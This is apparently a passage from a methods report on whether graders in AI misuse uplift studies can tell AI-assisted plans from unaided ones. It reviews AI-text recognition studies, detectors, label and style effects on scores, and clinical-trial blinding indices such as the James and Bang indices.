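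A figure such as 49.3% is hard to interpret alone, because a reader who calls every text AI recognises all the AI texts. The table therefore shows the average of the recognition rates for AI and human texts. This average is 50% for anyone who guesses, however often they answer "AI".

| Readers and AI texts | AI texts recognised | Human texts recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers who rarely or never wrote with models, GPT-4o articles | 56.7% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
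| Freelancers who often wrote with models, GPT-4o articles | 92.7% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Data specialists, GPT-4.1 plans | 14.3% | 66.7% | 40.5% |
| Data specialists, Llama 3.3 plans | 71.4% | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| Urologists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstracts | 40.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Urologists, Gemini 3 Flash abstracts | 50.9% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| Urologists, GPT-5.5 abstracts | 56.8% | 62.4% | 59.6% |

Accuracy also varied widely in earlier clinical tests. Hack and colleagues cite 44.7% in an ear, nose and throat study with 20 clinicians, 50% in an essay contest run by the journal *Stroke*, and 68% for abstracts by an early version of ChatGPT. In *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence*, stroke professionals, survivors and caregivers recognised 61% of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions.

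Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, come closest to testing whether working graders can guess the study arm. Two physicians scored lists of possible diagnoses for 79 emergency-room patients and guessed whether a doctor or a model had written each list. They answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists, and their accuracy was 14.8% for one physician and 2.7% for the other. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding succeeded. If those figures are shares of all the lists, however, the physician with 14.8% guessed on only 16.5% of them and was right nine times out of ten, while the other was right in fewer than one guess in five. A grader who can't place most texts may therefore still recognise a few with confidence.

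### Why the results differ

The reader's experience with models accounts for the widest gap in the table. Both groups of freelancers read the same first batch of 60 articles, so the texts can't explain the difference between them. Among the data specialists, 57.1% said they did not use AI tools at work. Judging by the urologists' results, subject knowledge doesn't seem to substitute for experience with models. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that people who claimed more domain expertise judged news articles more accurately (a correlation of 0.35), but its 1,054 participants as a group could not reliably tell model-written news from human news.

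Longer texts should be easier to recognise, because they hold more cues. If every 250 words contributed an independent separation of 0.5 standard deviations, the separation for a 1,000-word text would be 1.0, and the best possible hit rate would rise from 60% to 69%. The true gain is probably smaller, since a writer's habits recur from one passage to the next. The experiments don't isolate the effect of length. Hack and colleagues suggest that their figures may be low partly because abstracts are short, but the inexperienced freelancers did no better on whole articles. The lists of diagnoses in the emergency-room study were short and left little room for style.

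Recognition also depends on which model wrote the text, as the Llama and GPT plans show. Among the urology abstracts, GPT-5.5's were the easiest to recognise. They contained about twice as many numbers as the others, and Hack and colleagues suspect that this made them read as mechanical. Readers judged Claude's abstracts human 60.0% of the time, almost as often as the human-written ones. The risk of unblinding in an uplift study may therefore depend on which model participants use, even with the same graders and task.

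Nearly all these experiments used text that a model had written in full, whereas plans from a model arm usually mix the participant's writing with the model's. *LLM or Human?* (2026) asked 33 readers whether research abstracts were human-written, human-written with AI editing, or wholly generated. They chose "wholly generated" about 10% of the time. Of 33 abstracts that a model had edited, readers identified 18 correctly, took 11 for unaided human writing and judged four to be wholly generated. These readers suspected some AI help in nearly every abstract, so many of the 18 correct answers may come from that habit. A grader with the same habit would suspect control plans too, and would be less able to separate the arms.

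### Many answers to one prompt

Plans written with the same model may resemble one another in content as well as in style. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports that fully AI-generated peer reviews of the same paper shared more claims with one another than human reviews did, while human reviews that a model had only polished resembled unpolished ones in this respect. A grader who sees the same sequence of steps in several plans may suspect a common source even if the wording varies.

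The number of plans each grader reads therefore matters a great deal. If, for illustration, 30% of model-arm plans follow one recognisable outline and no control plan does, a grader who reads four model-arm plans has about an 8% chance of seeing that outline at least three times. With 20 model-arm plans, about half the load of an expert in the Amazon study, the chance is 96%. A grader who then assigns the plans with that outline to the model arm and all the rest to the control arm will classify about 65% of the plans correctly when the arms are of equal size. Reading many plans may also tire the grader. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy fell after about 30 judgments, but their participants averaged only about two judgments each, so that finding must rest on a small number of people.

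Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, placed two AI solutions among the submissions for each of two take-home exams at ETH Zurich, one with 134 students and the other with 122. Graders marked the same exercise across the whole class. The raw AI solutions were easy to tell from student work, so the researchers first removed repeated problem statements, extra headings and visible "thinking", and turned most bullet points into paragraphs. When told about the experiment after grading, all but one of the graders said they could not tell the AI solutions from the students', even once they knew which ones they were. The remaining grader had been suspicious while marking.

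This is encouraging for light editing but is a weak test of blinding. The graders were recalling their impressions, nobody had told them to expect AI text, and some students may have used chatbots themselves. AI solutions were also rare. A reader as accurate as the experienced freelancers, marking 136 submissions, two of them AI, would flag about two AI solutions and five student ones, so most of their suspicions would be wrong. In an uplift study with equal arms, 96% of the same reader's suspicions would be right. With only two AI solutions, each from a different model, graders also had little chance to notice a shared outline.

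The Thai bar exam experiment in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had a higher share of AI text, with language models making up eight of the 50 examinees. Three examiners each marked one essay question for all 50. The human examinees wrote by hand, and staff transcribed the models' answers into the same booklets. The prompt had asked the models for prose in the style of a handwritten student answer. The paper calls the examiners fully blinded because nobody had told them that any examinee was a model. Graders in uplift studies usually know that the study compares people with and without AI. *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* is closer to an uplift study in this respect. Three liver surgeons scored 14 short reviews written to one prompt, ten by AI tools and four by trainee surgeons, without knowing how many of each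 there were.

In all of these experiments, the AI answers came straight from a model, apart from light edits, rather than from a novice working with one for hours. No misuse uplift study appears to have published a test of whether its graders recognised which arm a plan came from, although unpublished checks may exist. The closest evidence comes from exams, grant documents and clinical notes, and none of those experiments combines expert graders, one shared prompt, equal arms and text written jointly by a person and a model.

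### Automatic detectors as a stand-in for a grader's guess

A detector is a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Researchers can run one on every submission before grading begins, without prompting the graders to think about AI help. If the detector separates the arms well, the texts differ in ways a grader might also notice, though the detector may rely on patterns that no person would see. If it fails, a perceptive grader may still be able to tell the arms apart. Russell and colleagues tested both detectors and human readers on the o1-Pro articles written to evade detection. The commercial detector Pangram caught 90.0% of them, GPTZero 46.7%, and the open-source methods Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars 23.3% and 6.7%. Four of the five experienced readers caught between 86.7% and 100%.

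Single short texts are hard for detectors too. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) tested 18 detection methods on 788,984 AI-written peer reviews and concluded that individual reviews remain difficult to identify. It also explored a method that takes the paper under review into account. An uplift study could similarly compare each plan with what the study's own model tends to write for that scenario.

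Text that mixes human and AI writing is the hardest to classify, and *CoCoNUTS* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks struggle with it. Saha and colleagues, as summarised in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), found that detectors often label human-written reviews as AI when a model has only polished them. *Sem-Detect* tries to avoid this by comparing claims as well as wording, and it misclassifies fewer than 3.5% of polished human reviews as AI. Whether a detector should flag polished text depends on its purpose. If a chatbot only tidied a participant's plan, a detector that flags the plan is wrong about who had the ideas but right about the study arm. A grader who reacts to the polish would make the same guess.

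An experiment by Kim and colleagues at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 shows how well a detector guesses the study arm when some people ignore the rules. Reviewers who were willing to work under either policy were randomly assigned to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help. The detector, Pangram, classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, and 35.4% of those under the permissive policy. If every review not classified as human counts as a guess of "permissive", the guesses are right for 64.6% of the permissive reviews and 48.2% of the reviews under the ban, an average of 56.4%. Accuracy was low partly because some reviewers broke the ban, as 22.5% of those under it admitted in an anonymous survey. A supervised control arm should comply better, and the same detector would then separate the arms more clearly.

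Plans from misuse studies may contain hazardous details that a study team cannot send to an outside company's detector, and the detectors that a team can run on its own computers were the weakest in the comparison by Russell and colleagues. The team can more safely check its own chat logs, which show how much of a plan a participant copied from the model but not whether a grader would notice.

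## How style can change a score, with or without a guess

A grader may recognise a chatbot's work without scoring it differently, or may give a plan a higher score because it is long and tidy without suspecting that a chatbot was involved. We therefore can't work out the effect of style on scores from recognition rates alone.

### Four routes from style to score

Suppose two participants work out the same plan, with the same steps and mistakes, but one has a chatbot write it up. A grader might score the two texts differently for any of four reasons.

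A grader who suspects AI help may expect a better plan and, where the text is vague, assume that the writer had the right detail in mind. This upward belief effect exaggerates the model's uplift. Another grader with the same suspicion may distrust the plan, because chatbots invent facts and the person who submitted the text may not understand it. This downward belief effect hides uplift. A grader who has not thought about AI may still like length, lists and polish, which is a style preference. The chatbot's version may also deserve a higher score because it is easier to follow (earned clarity).

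Only the two belief effects are unblinding, so perfect grader blinding would leave style preference and earned clarity in place.

Whether graders should give credit for clarity depends on what the study measures. If it measures what a participant could hand to an accomplice, clarity should count, because a plan that is easier to follow is a real benefit of using the model. Fluent prose adds little if the study measures how well the participant could carry out the plan alone, because the writer already knows what they meant. The Amazon study leaned towards the second view when it told technical experts not to mark plans down for bare bullet points.

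### Separating the routes with one text

Researchers could tell the routes apart with an experiment. They would take a plan from the model arm and prepare a plain version and a polished version that make the same claims in the same order. They would then randomly divide graders into six groups, each scoring one version under one of three conditions: a true label saying the plan was written with a language model, a false label saying it was written without one, or no label.

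| Comparison | What differs | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| True label against false label, same version | The stated source | The net belief effect, upward and downward combined |
| No label against each label, same version | Whether graders have to guess | What graders assume when nobody tells them |
| Polished against plain, same label | Style, with the stated source fixed | Style preference and earned clarity |
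| Polished against plain, no label | Style, and any suspicion it arouses | All four routes together |
| The polished–plain gap without a label, minus the same gap under a fixed label | The suspicion that polish arouses | Unblinding by the text |

The last row matters most for grader blinding. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose polish adds 0.5 points whatever a grader believes, and certainty that a model helped adds another 0.4. Under a fixed label, the polished version scores 0.5 points higher than the plain one. Without a label, graders put the chance of AI help at 30% for the plain version and 80% for the polished one, and they give credit in proportion to that chance. The polished version then scores 0.5 + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.7 points higher, so unblinding accounts for 0.2 points of the gap.

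That is half of the 0.4-point gap between the true and false labels. A label makes a grader certain about the study arm, while polished writing only makes them suspect it. If suspicion works like a weaker label, label experiments overstate how much a typical unblinded grader's scores would change.

The design can understate the effect of graders' beliefs in two ways. Graders may not believe a label that marks a polished text as unaided, which would shrink the difference between the labels. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If half the graders add 0.4 points because of their beliefs and the other half subtract 0.4, the average stays the same even though every score has changed. To detect this, researchers would have to ask graders what they think of AI before scoring starts, then compare the scores of those who think well of it with the scores of those who don't.

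Researchers need a different test to tell whether graders gave the polished version extra points for its style or because it was clearer. They could give both versions to other readers and ask them questions about the content. If readers of the polished version answer no better and no faster, the extra points were not for clarity.

A study needs fewer people if each reader scores a text twice and serves as their own comparison. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants gave their impressions of a text's author, learned that a stated percentage of the text came from AI, and answered the same questions again. The drawback is that readers can see what changed between the two ratings and may adjust their answers to what they think the researchers expect.

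### Experiments that change only the label

The experiment closest to the label half of the design used literary texts. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. For each style, participants chose whether the passage from the book or the one by GPT-4 matched it better. The 556 participants saw either no author labels, true labels or reversed labels.

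Participants chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with reversed labels. The texts were identical in all three conditions, so the labels alone caused the 13.7-point difference between the last two figures. The earlier formula for pairs of texts, Φ(d/√2), converts these figures into standard deviations of a passage's appeal. A human label raised a passage's appeal by about 0.25 more than an AI label did, and GPT-4's passages had an advantage of about 0.17 apart from the labels. The unlabelled choices imply nearly the same advantage, 0.19. Liking for the AI text and dislike of the AI label therefore seem to have been separate effects that added together, as the thought experiment assumes.

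Some of the shift may reflect Queneau's prestige rather than readers' views of AI, because the human label named him, a celebrated author, and the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and found the same pattern, but only with language models as judges.

Those model judges were more sensitive to labels than people were. Thirteen models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with reversed labels, a shift of 34.3 points between the two labeled conditions. A study team that replaces its human graders with a language model would therefore still face belief effects if anything in the model's input revealed the source.

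Another experiment did not find this penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people each read one of two stories of about 200 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both, but the line above the story named a human author, named Claude, or was missing. On a seven-point scale that combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

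The labels did change what readers believed. Readers' guesses at the writing time had a geometric mean of 148 minutes for the "human" story and 6 minutes for the "AI" story. Readers who thought poorly of AI were less willing to recommend the story under the AI label than under the human one, but this difference disappeared among readers who thought well of AI. A small average effect can hide larger effects among subgroups, as in the example where half the graders add points and half subtract them.

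The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate penalty. Its means and standard deviations give a rough 95% interval of −0.24 to 0.64 points for the human label's advantage, and the upper end is nearly half a standard deviation. Todasco and Cesare excluded the 43 people who could not recall the label. Excluding them makes sense for measuring the effect of a belief, but their failure to recall the label shows how easily readers overlook even an explicit statement about the source.

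Reviews of earlier work find penalties more often than not. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, found that disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people had already suspected it. These experiments measured trust in people and organisations, not the quality of a text. In an experiment by Rae that *LLM or Human?* summarises, an AI label left trust in the quality of the text unchanged but made its writer seem less qualified. That might not affect a grader who scores only what is on the page, but it would be more likely to affect one who has to judge whether the writer could have supplied more detail, as the Amazon rule requires.

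*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that Li and Yang (2024) also found no significant effect of an AI label on either AI-generated or human-written content. An AI label did not raise the average rating above that of a human label in any experiment described here. But most of these experiments asked about liking, trust or literary style, where many people consider AI the worse author. Graders of technical plans might consider a model better informed than a novice, in which case an AI label could raise scores.

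### Suspicion without a label

Graders in an uplift study see no label saying whether AI was used, so they can only suspect it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers for an American master's programme in public policy each rated up to 100 application essays for quality and likelihood of AI authorship, both on six-point scales. Half of the essays were probably written by AI, according to a commercial detector.

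The officers could somewhat distinguish AI-written essays from human-written ones (an AUC of 0.70), and they scored essays lower the more they suspected AI. After adjustment for a machine-made measure of essay quality and for whether the detector had classed the essay as AI-written, each step up the suspicion scale was associated with a rating about 0.12 lower. If the ratings are on the original scale, an essay that an officer called "very likely AI" scored about 0.6 points below an equally good one called "very likely human". Actual AI authorship made no detectable difference to ratings after accounting for suspicion and quality.

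This looks like a downward belief effect, but Isley and colleagues did not assign suspicion at random. The low opinion may have caused the suspicion, if officers who found an essay hollow concluded that a chatbot wrote it. The machine-made quality measure can't rule this out, because it correlated at 0.70 with the officers' own ratings and so misses some of what they saw. The programme also forbade AI, so officers may have been punishing what they took for cheating. Graders in an uplift study have no such reason to mark down the model arm, which is allowed to use a model.

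In the programme's real decisions, style and suspicion had opposite effects. Each AI-written essay in an application was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for the applicant's record. When Isley and colleagues also adjusted for the quality of the essays, the penalty grew to 2.6 points, because AI had improved the writing, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and this had hidden part of the penalty. An uplift study could contain the same two effects, and its final score would show only their sum.

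### Length and polish when nobody suspects

Length is the easiest feature to measure, and a field experiment shows how strongly it can correlate with scores. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot. Pairs wrote a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Pairs in one arm had to follow a set procedure for working with Copilot together, and pairs in the other worked as they liked. GPT-4o-mini scored the plans out of 22.

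On the first task, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with word count. On a second task, which people did alone, the correlation was 0.44, though 68% of those documents got full marks, which leaves little variation for length to explain. On the first task, the pairs who worked freely wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for the others, and scored 4.96 points higher. Adjusting for length cut this gap by a third, to 3.34 points.

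Farach and colleagues treat the link between length and score as grader bias, but longer plans may have partly deserved their higher scores. The rubric gave half-points for each opportunity or risk that a plan described clearly, tied to a named system or person, and assessed. A plan that earned all of those points would have to be longer than one that earned few. Eight trained raters who did not know the study arms scored a sample of the documents, and they ranked the plans from the first task much as the model had (a correlation of 0.79). Either the human raters also liked length, or the longer plans were better. An uplift study that adjusts its scores for word count may therefore remove part of the real uplift.

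An experiment on learning is more informative about human graders, because only one arm had AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Three or four graders with a master's degree or doctorate, out of a pool of 311, scored each essay without knowing the arm. A language model also scored the essays, and the main analysis averages the human and AI scores.

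Essays from the AI arm scored 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale (p = 0.245) and were about 9% longer, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes wrote that graders rated the AI arm's essays higher in quality. In the July version, they wrote that quality changed little while students had AI.

The gain varied with how students used the model. Those who had it do the work for them gained 0.54 standard deviations in overall quality over the control arm, while those who mainly had it explain things gained 0.05. A week later all the students wrote another essay without AI, and the first group's advantage had fallen to 0.02. This suggests that the gain came from the assisted text rather than from an improvement in the students' ability. The model may have supplied better content, the graders may have liked its style, or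 they may have given credit for suspected AI help. The data can't separate these explanations, and the students chose how to use the model. A detector classified more than half of the first group's text as AI-generated, but if graders penalised what they recognised, the penalty was too small to cancel the gain.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* found a similar pattern among ordinary readers. Readers did not penalize AI-altered posts that had no label. Richer prompts made the posts seem better but also made the AI easier to detect, so some of the features that impress readers may also reveal the source. The paper's practical concern is that prompts that add new content can make a post more credible even though nobody has checked the additions.

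A confident tone may have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues report that, in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the language models that annotated participants' notes found confidence more often in the model arm, by 33 percentage points. A grader who can't check every claim may mistake confidence for knowledge. None of these studies compared polished and unpolished versions of the same content, so none cleanly measures style preference.

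### From a recognisable style to a biased uplift score

The argument that recognisable style biases uplift scores through unblinding has five premises:

1. The arms differ in style.
2. Graders notice the difference and connect it with AI help.
3. Graders believe something about what AI help does to a plan.
4. That belief moves the score.
5. The rubric leaves room for the score to move.

All five conditions have to hold. Style preference requires fewer, since it can bias scores if the arms differ in style, graders prefer the model arm's style, and the rubric lets that preference affect the score.

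In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the model arm wrote longer notes with more lists, which is direct evidence that the arms differ in style. But people may also use a model to think and still do their own writing. In the learning experiment, about 68% of the students who were allowed AI used it, and roughly a third of those had it do the work for them. The AI arm's essays were no more alike than the control arm's, and a detector classified only 12 percentage points more of their text as AI-generated. Those students were there to learn, though, and participants who must hand in a plan before time runs out have more reason to let the model write.

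The case that graders notice AI writing is weaker, since most specialists in published tests recognise it poorly. The admissions officers did moderately well, but researchers had asked them to rate each essay for signs of AI. A grader working through a technical rubric may never consider who wrote the text. This objection is strong for a grader who reads a few short plans and weaker for one who reads dozens on the same scenario.

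Telling graders little about a study can keep them from forming beliefs that affect their scores. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), two economics students checked a sample of the grades that an AI had given. They knew that the participants had done a task for an experiment, but nothing about the hypothesis or the participant sample. This would be hard to do in a misuse study, because experts who score attack plans can easily guess why someone wants them scored.

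Specialists in this field seem to expect AI to help. Hong and colleagues report that, before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) predicted that 27.0% of novices would complete the core tasks with language models and 12.0% with the internet only. Both forecasts were well above what either arm achieved. These people were forecasting laboratory success, not grading plans, but a grader who shared their expectation would tend to show an upward belief effect. Other experts may distrust chatbots, and with enough graders of both kinds the effects could cancel on average, but they are unlikely to cancel on any one plan scored by a panel of four.

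The premise that a grader's belief changes the score is the least tested. The label experiments show that this can happen, but their participants were mostly lay readers judging stories, passages and posts. An expert who checks each step of a plan against what they know has much firmer grounds for a score than a reader rating a story for enjoyment, so a belief about the author may hardly affect them. The admissions officers are the closest to expert graders, but it is uncertain whether their beliefs influenced their scores or the other way around. None of these experiments gave domain experts the same technical plan under different labels, so for misuse studies even the direction of the effect is unknown. Researchers could run that experiment safely with a harmless laboratory or engineering plan.

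Studies differ in how much room their rubrics leave for style or a grader's suspicion to affect the score, and researchers partly control this. Fixed-answer tests leave none. A detailed rubric leaves less room, which is the best objection to this premise, but it still leaves some. Farach and colleagues' rubric awarded points for specific items, and their trained raters still agreed only modestly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.47 (1 would mean identical scores). The rubric in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) includes a category for how human-written the essay seems, so a grader's suspicion directly affects the score. Estimates of a plan's chance of success, like those in the Amazon study, don't mention AI but leave plenty of room for a grader's belief to affect the score.

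Scores for separate items can show where a gain comes from. In the learning experiment, the AI arm gained 0.17 standard deviations for accuracy, 0.17 for organisation, 0.15 for style and 0.05 for use of evidence. If graders had rewarded only style, and only under the headings that cover it, accuracy should not have risen as much as organisation. But a grader who likes a text may give it higher marks under every heading, and none of the four gains was statistically significant.

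## Asking graders to guess the arm

The easiest of these premises to check is whether graders notice the arm, because the study team can ask them. Clinical researchers have asked patients, doctors and assessors in blinded trials the same question for decades, but have disagreed for much of that time about what the answers show.

### The question that clinical trials ask

Before anyone reveals the assignments, the researchers ask each person which treatment they think the patient received. *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (Kolahi, Bang and Park, 2009) describes two common formats. In the shorter one, people choose between "active", "placebo" and "do not know". The longer one has five options because it separates strong beliefs from weaker ones. In some trials, the researchers then ask the people who answered "do not know" to pick a treatment anyway.

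Few blinded trials report asking anyone to guess the arm. Kolahi and colleagues cite one survey in which 31 of 1,599 blinded trials (2%) reported a test of blinding, and another in which 15 of 191 (8%) did. Among the trials with a test in the larger survey, 74% had asked only the participants and 13% only the people who collected data, so there is little experience with testing outcome assessors, the closest clinical equivalent of graders. *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (Sackett, 2007) notes that in three reviews of blinded trials, the tests found successful blinding half the time or less. Researchers may be more likely to test blinding when they have reason to doubt it, so that rate may not hold for other trials.

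### The James index and the Bang index

The obvious way to summarize graders' guesses is to compare the share that are correct with the 50% expected by chance. This leaves open how to treat "don't know" answers, and it combines the two arms into one figure. Statisticians have proposed blinding indices to deal with these problems.

James and colleagues published theirs in *An index for assessing blindness in a multi-centre clinical trial* (1996), using a trial of disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence. It gives one number for the whole study, from 0 for a complete lack of blinding to 1 for complete blinding. In a study with two arms the formula reduces to

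James index = [1 + D + (1 − D) × K] / 2, with K = (O − E) / E.

D is the share of all answers that are "don't know". O is the share of wrong guesses among people who guessed, and E is the share that would be wrong if guesses were unrelated to the arms. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives the full version, which weights each answer 0 if it is right, 0.5 if it is wrong and 1 if it is "don't know". With two arms, the 0.5 cancels out of K. If both arms also have the same number of guesses, the James index is the share of all answers that are either wrong or "don't know". Random guessing with no "don't know" answers therefore gives 0.5.

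Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed a separate index for each arm:

Bang index for an arm = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers in that arm.

It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means everyone guessed correctly, 0 is consistent with perfect blinding, and −1 means everyone guessed the wrong arm.

Suppose graders in an uplift study read 50 plans from each arm and give one answer per plan. They label 30 of the model-arm plans "model" and 10 "control", and answer "don't know" for 10, so Bang's index for that arm is (30 − 10)/50 = 0.40. They label 22 of the control plans "model" and 18 "control", and answer "don't know" for 10, so the index for that arm is (18 − 22)/50 = −0.08. For the James index, the share of "don't know" answers, D, is 20/100 = 0.20. The graders were wrong in 32 of 80 guesses, so the observed share of wrong guesses, O, is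 0.40. The share expected by chance, E, is 0.50, so K is (0.40 − 0.50)/0.50 = −0.20, and the index is (1 + 0.20 − 0.80 × 0.20)/2 = 0.52.

The table shows this example and three other invented patterns, each with 50 plans per arm. The answers are in the order "model", "control", "don't know".

| Pattern | Model-arm plans | Control plans | Guesses that are right | James index | Bang index, model arm | Bang index, control arm |
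|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30, 10, 10 | 22, 18, 10 | 60% | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Same accuracy in both arms | 24, 16, 10 | 16, 24, 10 | 60% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Few guesses, all correct | 8, 0, 42 | 0, 8, 42 | 100% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| "Model" for every plan | 50, 0, 0 | 50, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

### What the pair of Bang indices adds

In the worked example the graders were right in 60% of their guesses, but the pair of indices shows that their accuracy differed between the arms. They said "model" in 52 of their 80 guesses, so they were right about most model-arm plans and wrong about slightly more than half of the control plans on which they guessed. Much of the model arm's index of 0.40 comes from this tendency to say "model", which would produce correct guesses in that arm even if the texts were indistinguishable.

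The difference in how often the graders guessed "model" for each arm measures how well they told the arms apart. They guessed "model" for 60% of model-arm plans and 44% of control plans, a gap of 16 percentage points. The graders with equal accuracy in both arms show the same gap (48% and 32%) without the lean toward guessing "model". Better instructions might reduce the lean, because it comes from the graders' assumptions, for example that any fluent plan must be a chatbot's. Instructions won't remove the gap, because it comes from the texts.

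The sample is small, so these estimates are very uncertain. Assuming the guesses are independent, the 95% interval is 0.18 to 0.62 for the model arm's index and −0.33 to 0.17 for the control arm's. The two indices sum to 0.32, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.65. The model arm's index is therefore clearly above zero, but the evidence that these graders could tell the arms apart is borderline.

Muñoz Laguna and colleagues list the cutoffs in use, which they call ad hoc. A study passes if its James index is above 0.5, or if its Bang's index is within 0.2 or 0.3 of zero. The example study passes on the James index but fails on the model arm's Bang's index. The coordinators' guesses in the disulfiram trial also gave conflicting results. When Muñoz Laguna and colleagues combined the trial's two disulfiram arms, Bang's index was 0.43 for disulfiram and 0.03 for the control substance, riboflavin,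 while the James index was 0.52. That trial had twice as many people on disulfiram as on riboflavin, and Bang's index does not handle unequal arms well. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise reporting estimates with intervals instead of relying on cutoffs.

When participants hope for the real treatment, those in both arms commonly guess that they received it. In one acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, all 42 people in the real arm and 19 of the 21 in the sham arm guessed that they had received real acupuncture. Bang's index was 1.00 for the real arm and −0.81 for the sham arm, although the two arms' beliefs hardly differed. Graders who suspect AI use in every submission would produce the same pattern. Their suspicion may lower or raise all the scores, but it does not by itself favour one arm.

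A negative Bang index in both arms is a cause for concern, although it counts as ideal on the James index. If every grader mistook model plans for control plans and the reverse, the James index would be 1, yet the graders would have told the texts apart perfectly. Their beliefs would differ by arm as much as in a fully unblinded study. Something close to this happened among the 21 specialists who judged data management plans for Zeinali and colleagues. Bang's formula gives 0.33 for the human plan, 0.43 for the Llama plan and −0.71 for the GPT plan, which most of the specialists thought a person had written.

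### How "don't know" can mislead

The James index rises with every "don't know", on the assumption that the answer is honest. People may instead choose it because it sounds impartial. In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) report that 8 of 28 patients (29%) answered "don't know" at one site of their heart trial, compared with 52 of 72 (72%) at another. They attribute the difference to how staff and patients talked to each other.

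Graders have an extra reason to choose "don't know", because they were hired to score blind and a guess may feel like an admission of failure. The table's third pattern shows how those answers can hide unblinding. Eight plans per arm completely revealed their arm, yet the James index is 0.84 and both Bang indices fall inside the stricter cutoff. One of the physicians who scored emergency-room diagnoses for Brodeur and colleagues may have been in that position.

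Petroff and colleagues would drop the "don't know" option and make everyone choose an arm, though they acknowledge that people who dislike guessing may leave the question blank. Their index is the share of people in the active arm who guess "active" minus the share in the control arm who do. It accounts for a tendency to guess one arm more often and for arms of unequal size, but it gives one number for the whole study. For data that already contain "don't know" answers, they suggest splitting those answers equally between the arms. In the table, that gives 0.16 for each of the first three patterns, so it doesn't distinguish a little knowledge about many plans from certainty about a few.

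Asking people who answer "don't know" to guess anyway gives more information than asking once. Researchers did this in a trial of a cholesterol drug in older people, and Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reprint the counts. Among people who guessed at once, 77% of those on the drug and 48% of those on placebo said they were taking the drug. Among those who guessed only when pressed, the figures were 48% and 44%. So the people who first answered "don't know" had almost no idea which treatment they were getting, which the first question alone could not establish.

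### A check from a trial of AI

A trial comparing AI with sonographers, the technicians who take ultrasound images, provides an example of a full set of answers for AI work. Cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations and were asked whether AI or a sonographer had made each one. According to Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, they answered "don't know" in 1,520 of 3,495 cases, and their guesses in the remaining cases were right 57% of the time. Bang's index was 0.07 for the AI arm and 0.09 for the sonographer arm, and the James index was 0.68.

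Muñoz Laguna and colleagues interpret this as random guessing. But the two Bang indices sum to 0.16, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.19 that excludes zero, so the cardiologists had picked up some cue to the arm. Even a faint cue is statistically detectable in a trial this large, and whether it matters depends on its size. The result does not transfer to attack plans, because interpreting a scan probably leaves much less room for style than writing pages of prose.

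### The case against asking

A correct guess doesn't prove that blinding failed. If a drug works, patients who recover will tend to guess correctly that they received it, because they infer the treatment from its benefit rather than from a clue such as an odd-tasting pill.

Three letters that the *BMJ* printed in May 2004 under the heading *Turning a blind eye* made this argument. Altman, Schulz and Moher (2004), who worked on the CONSORT checklist, wrote that outcomes might well influence people's guesses, so blinding would appear to fail more often in trials where the treatment had a marked effect. Senn (2004) went further, writing that in a successful trial "there should be unblinding through efficacy". In his view, it matters only that nothing else distinguishes the treatments.

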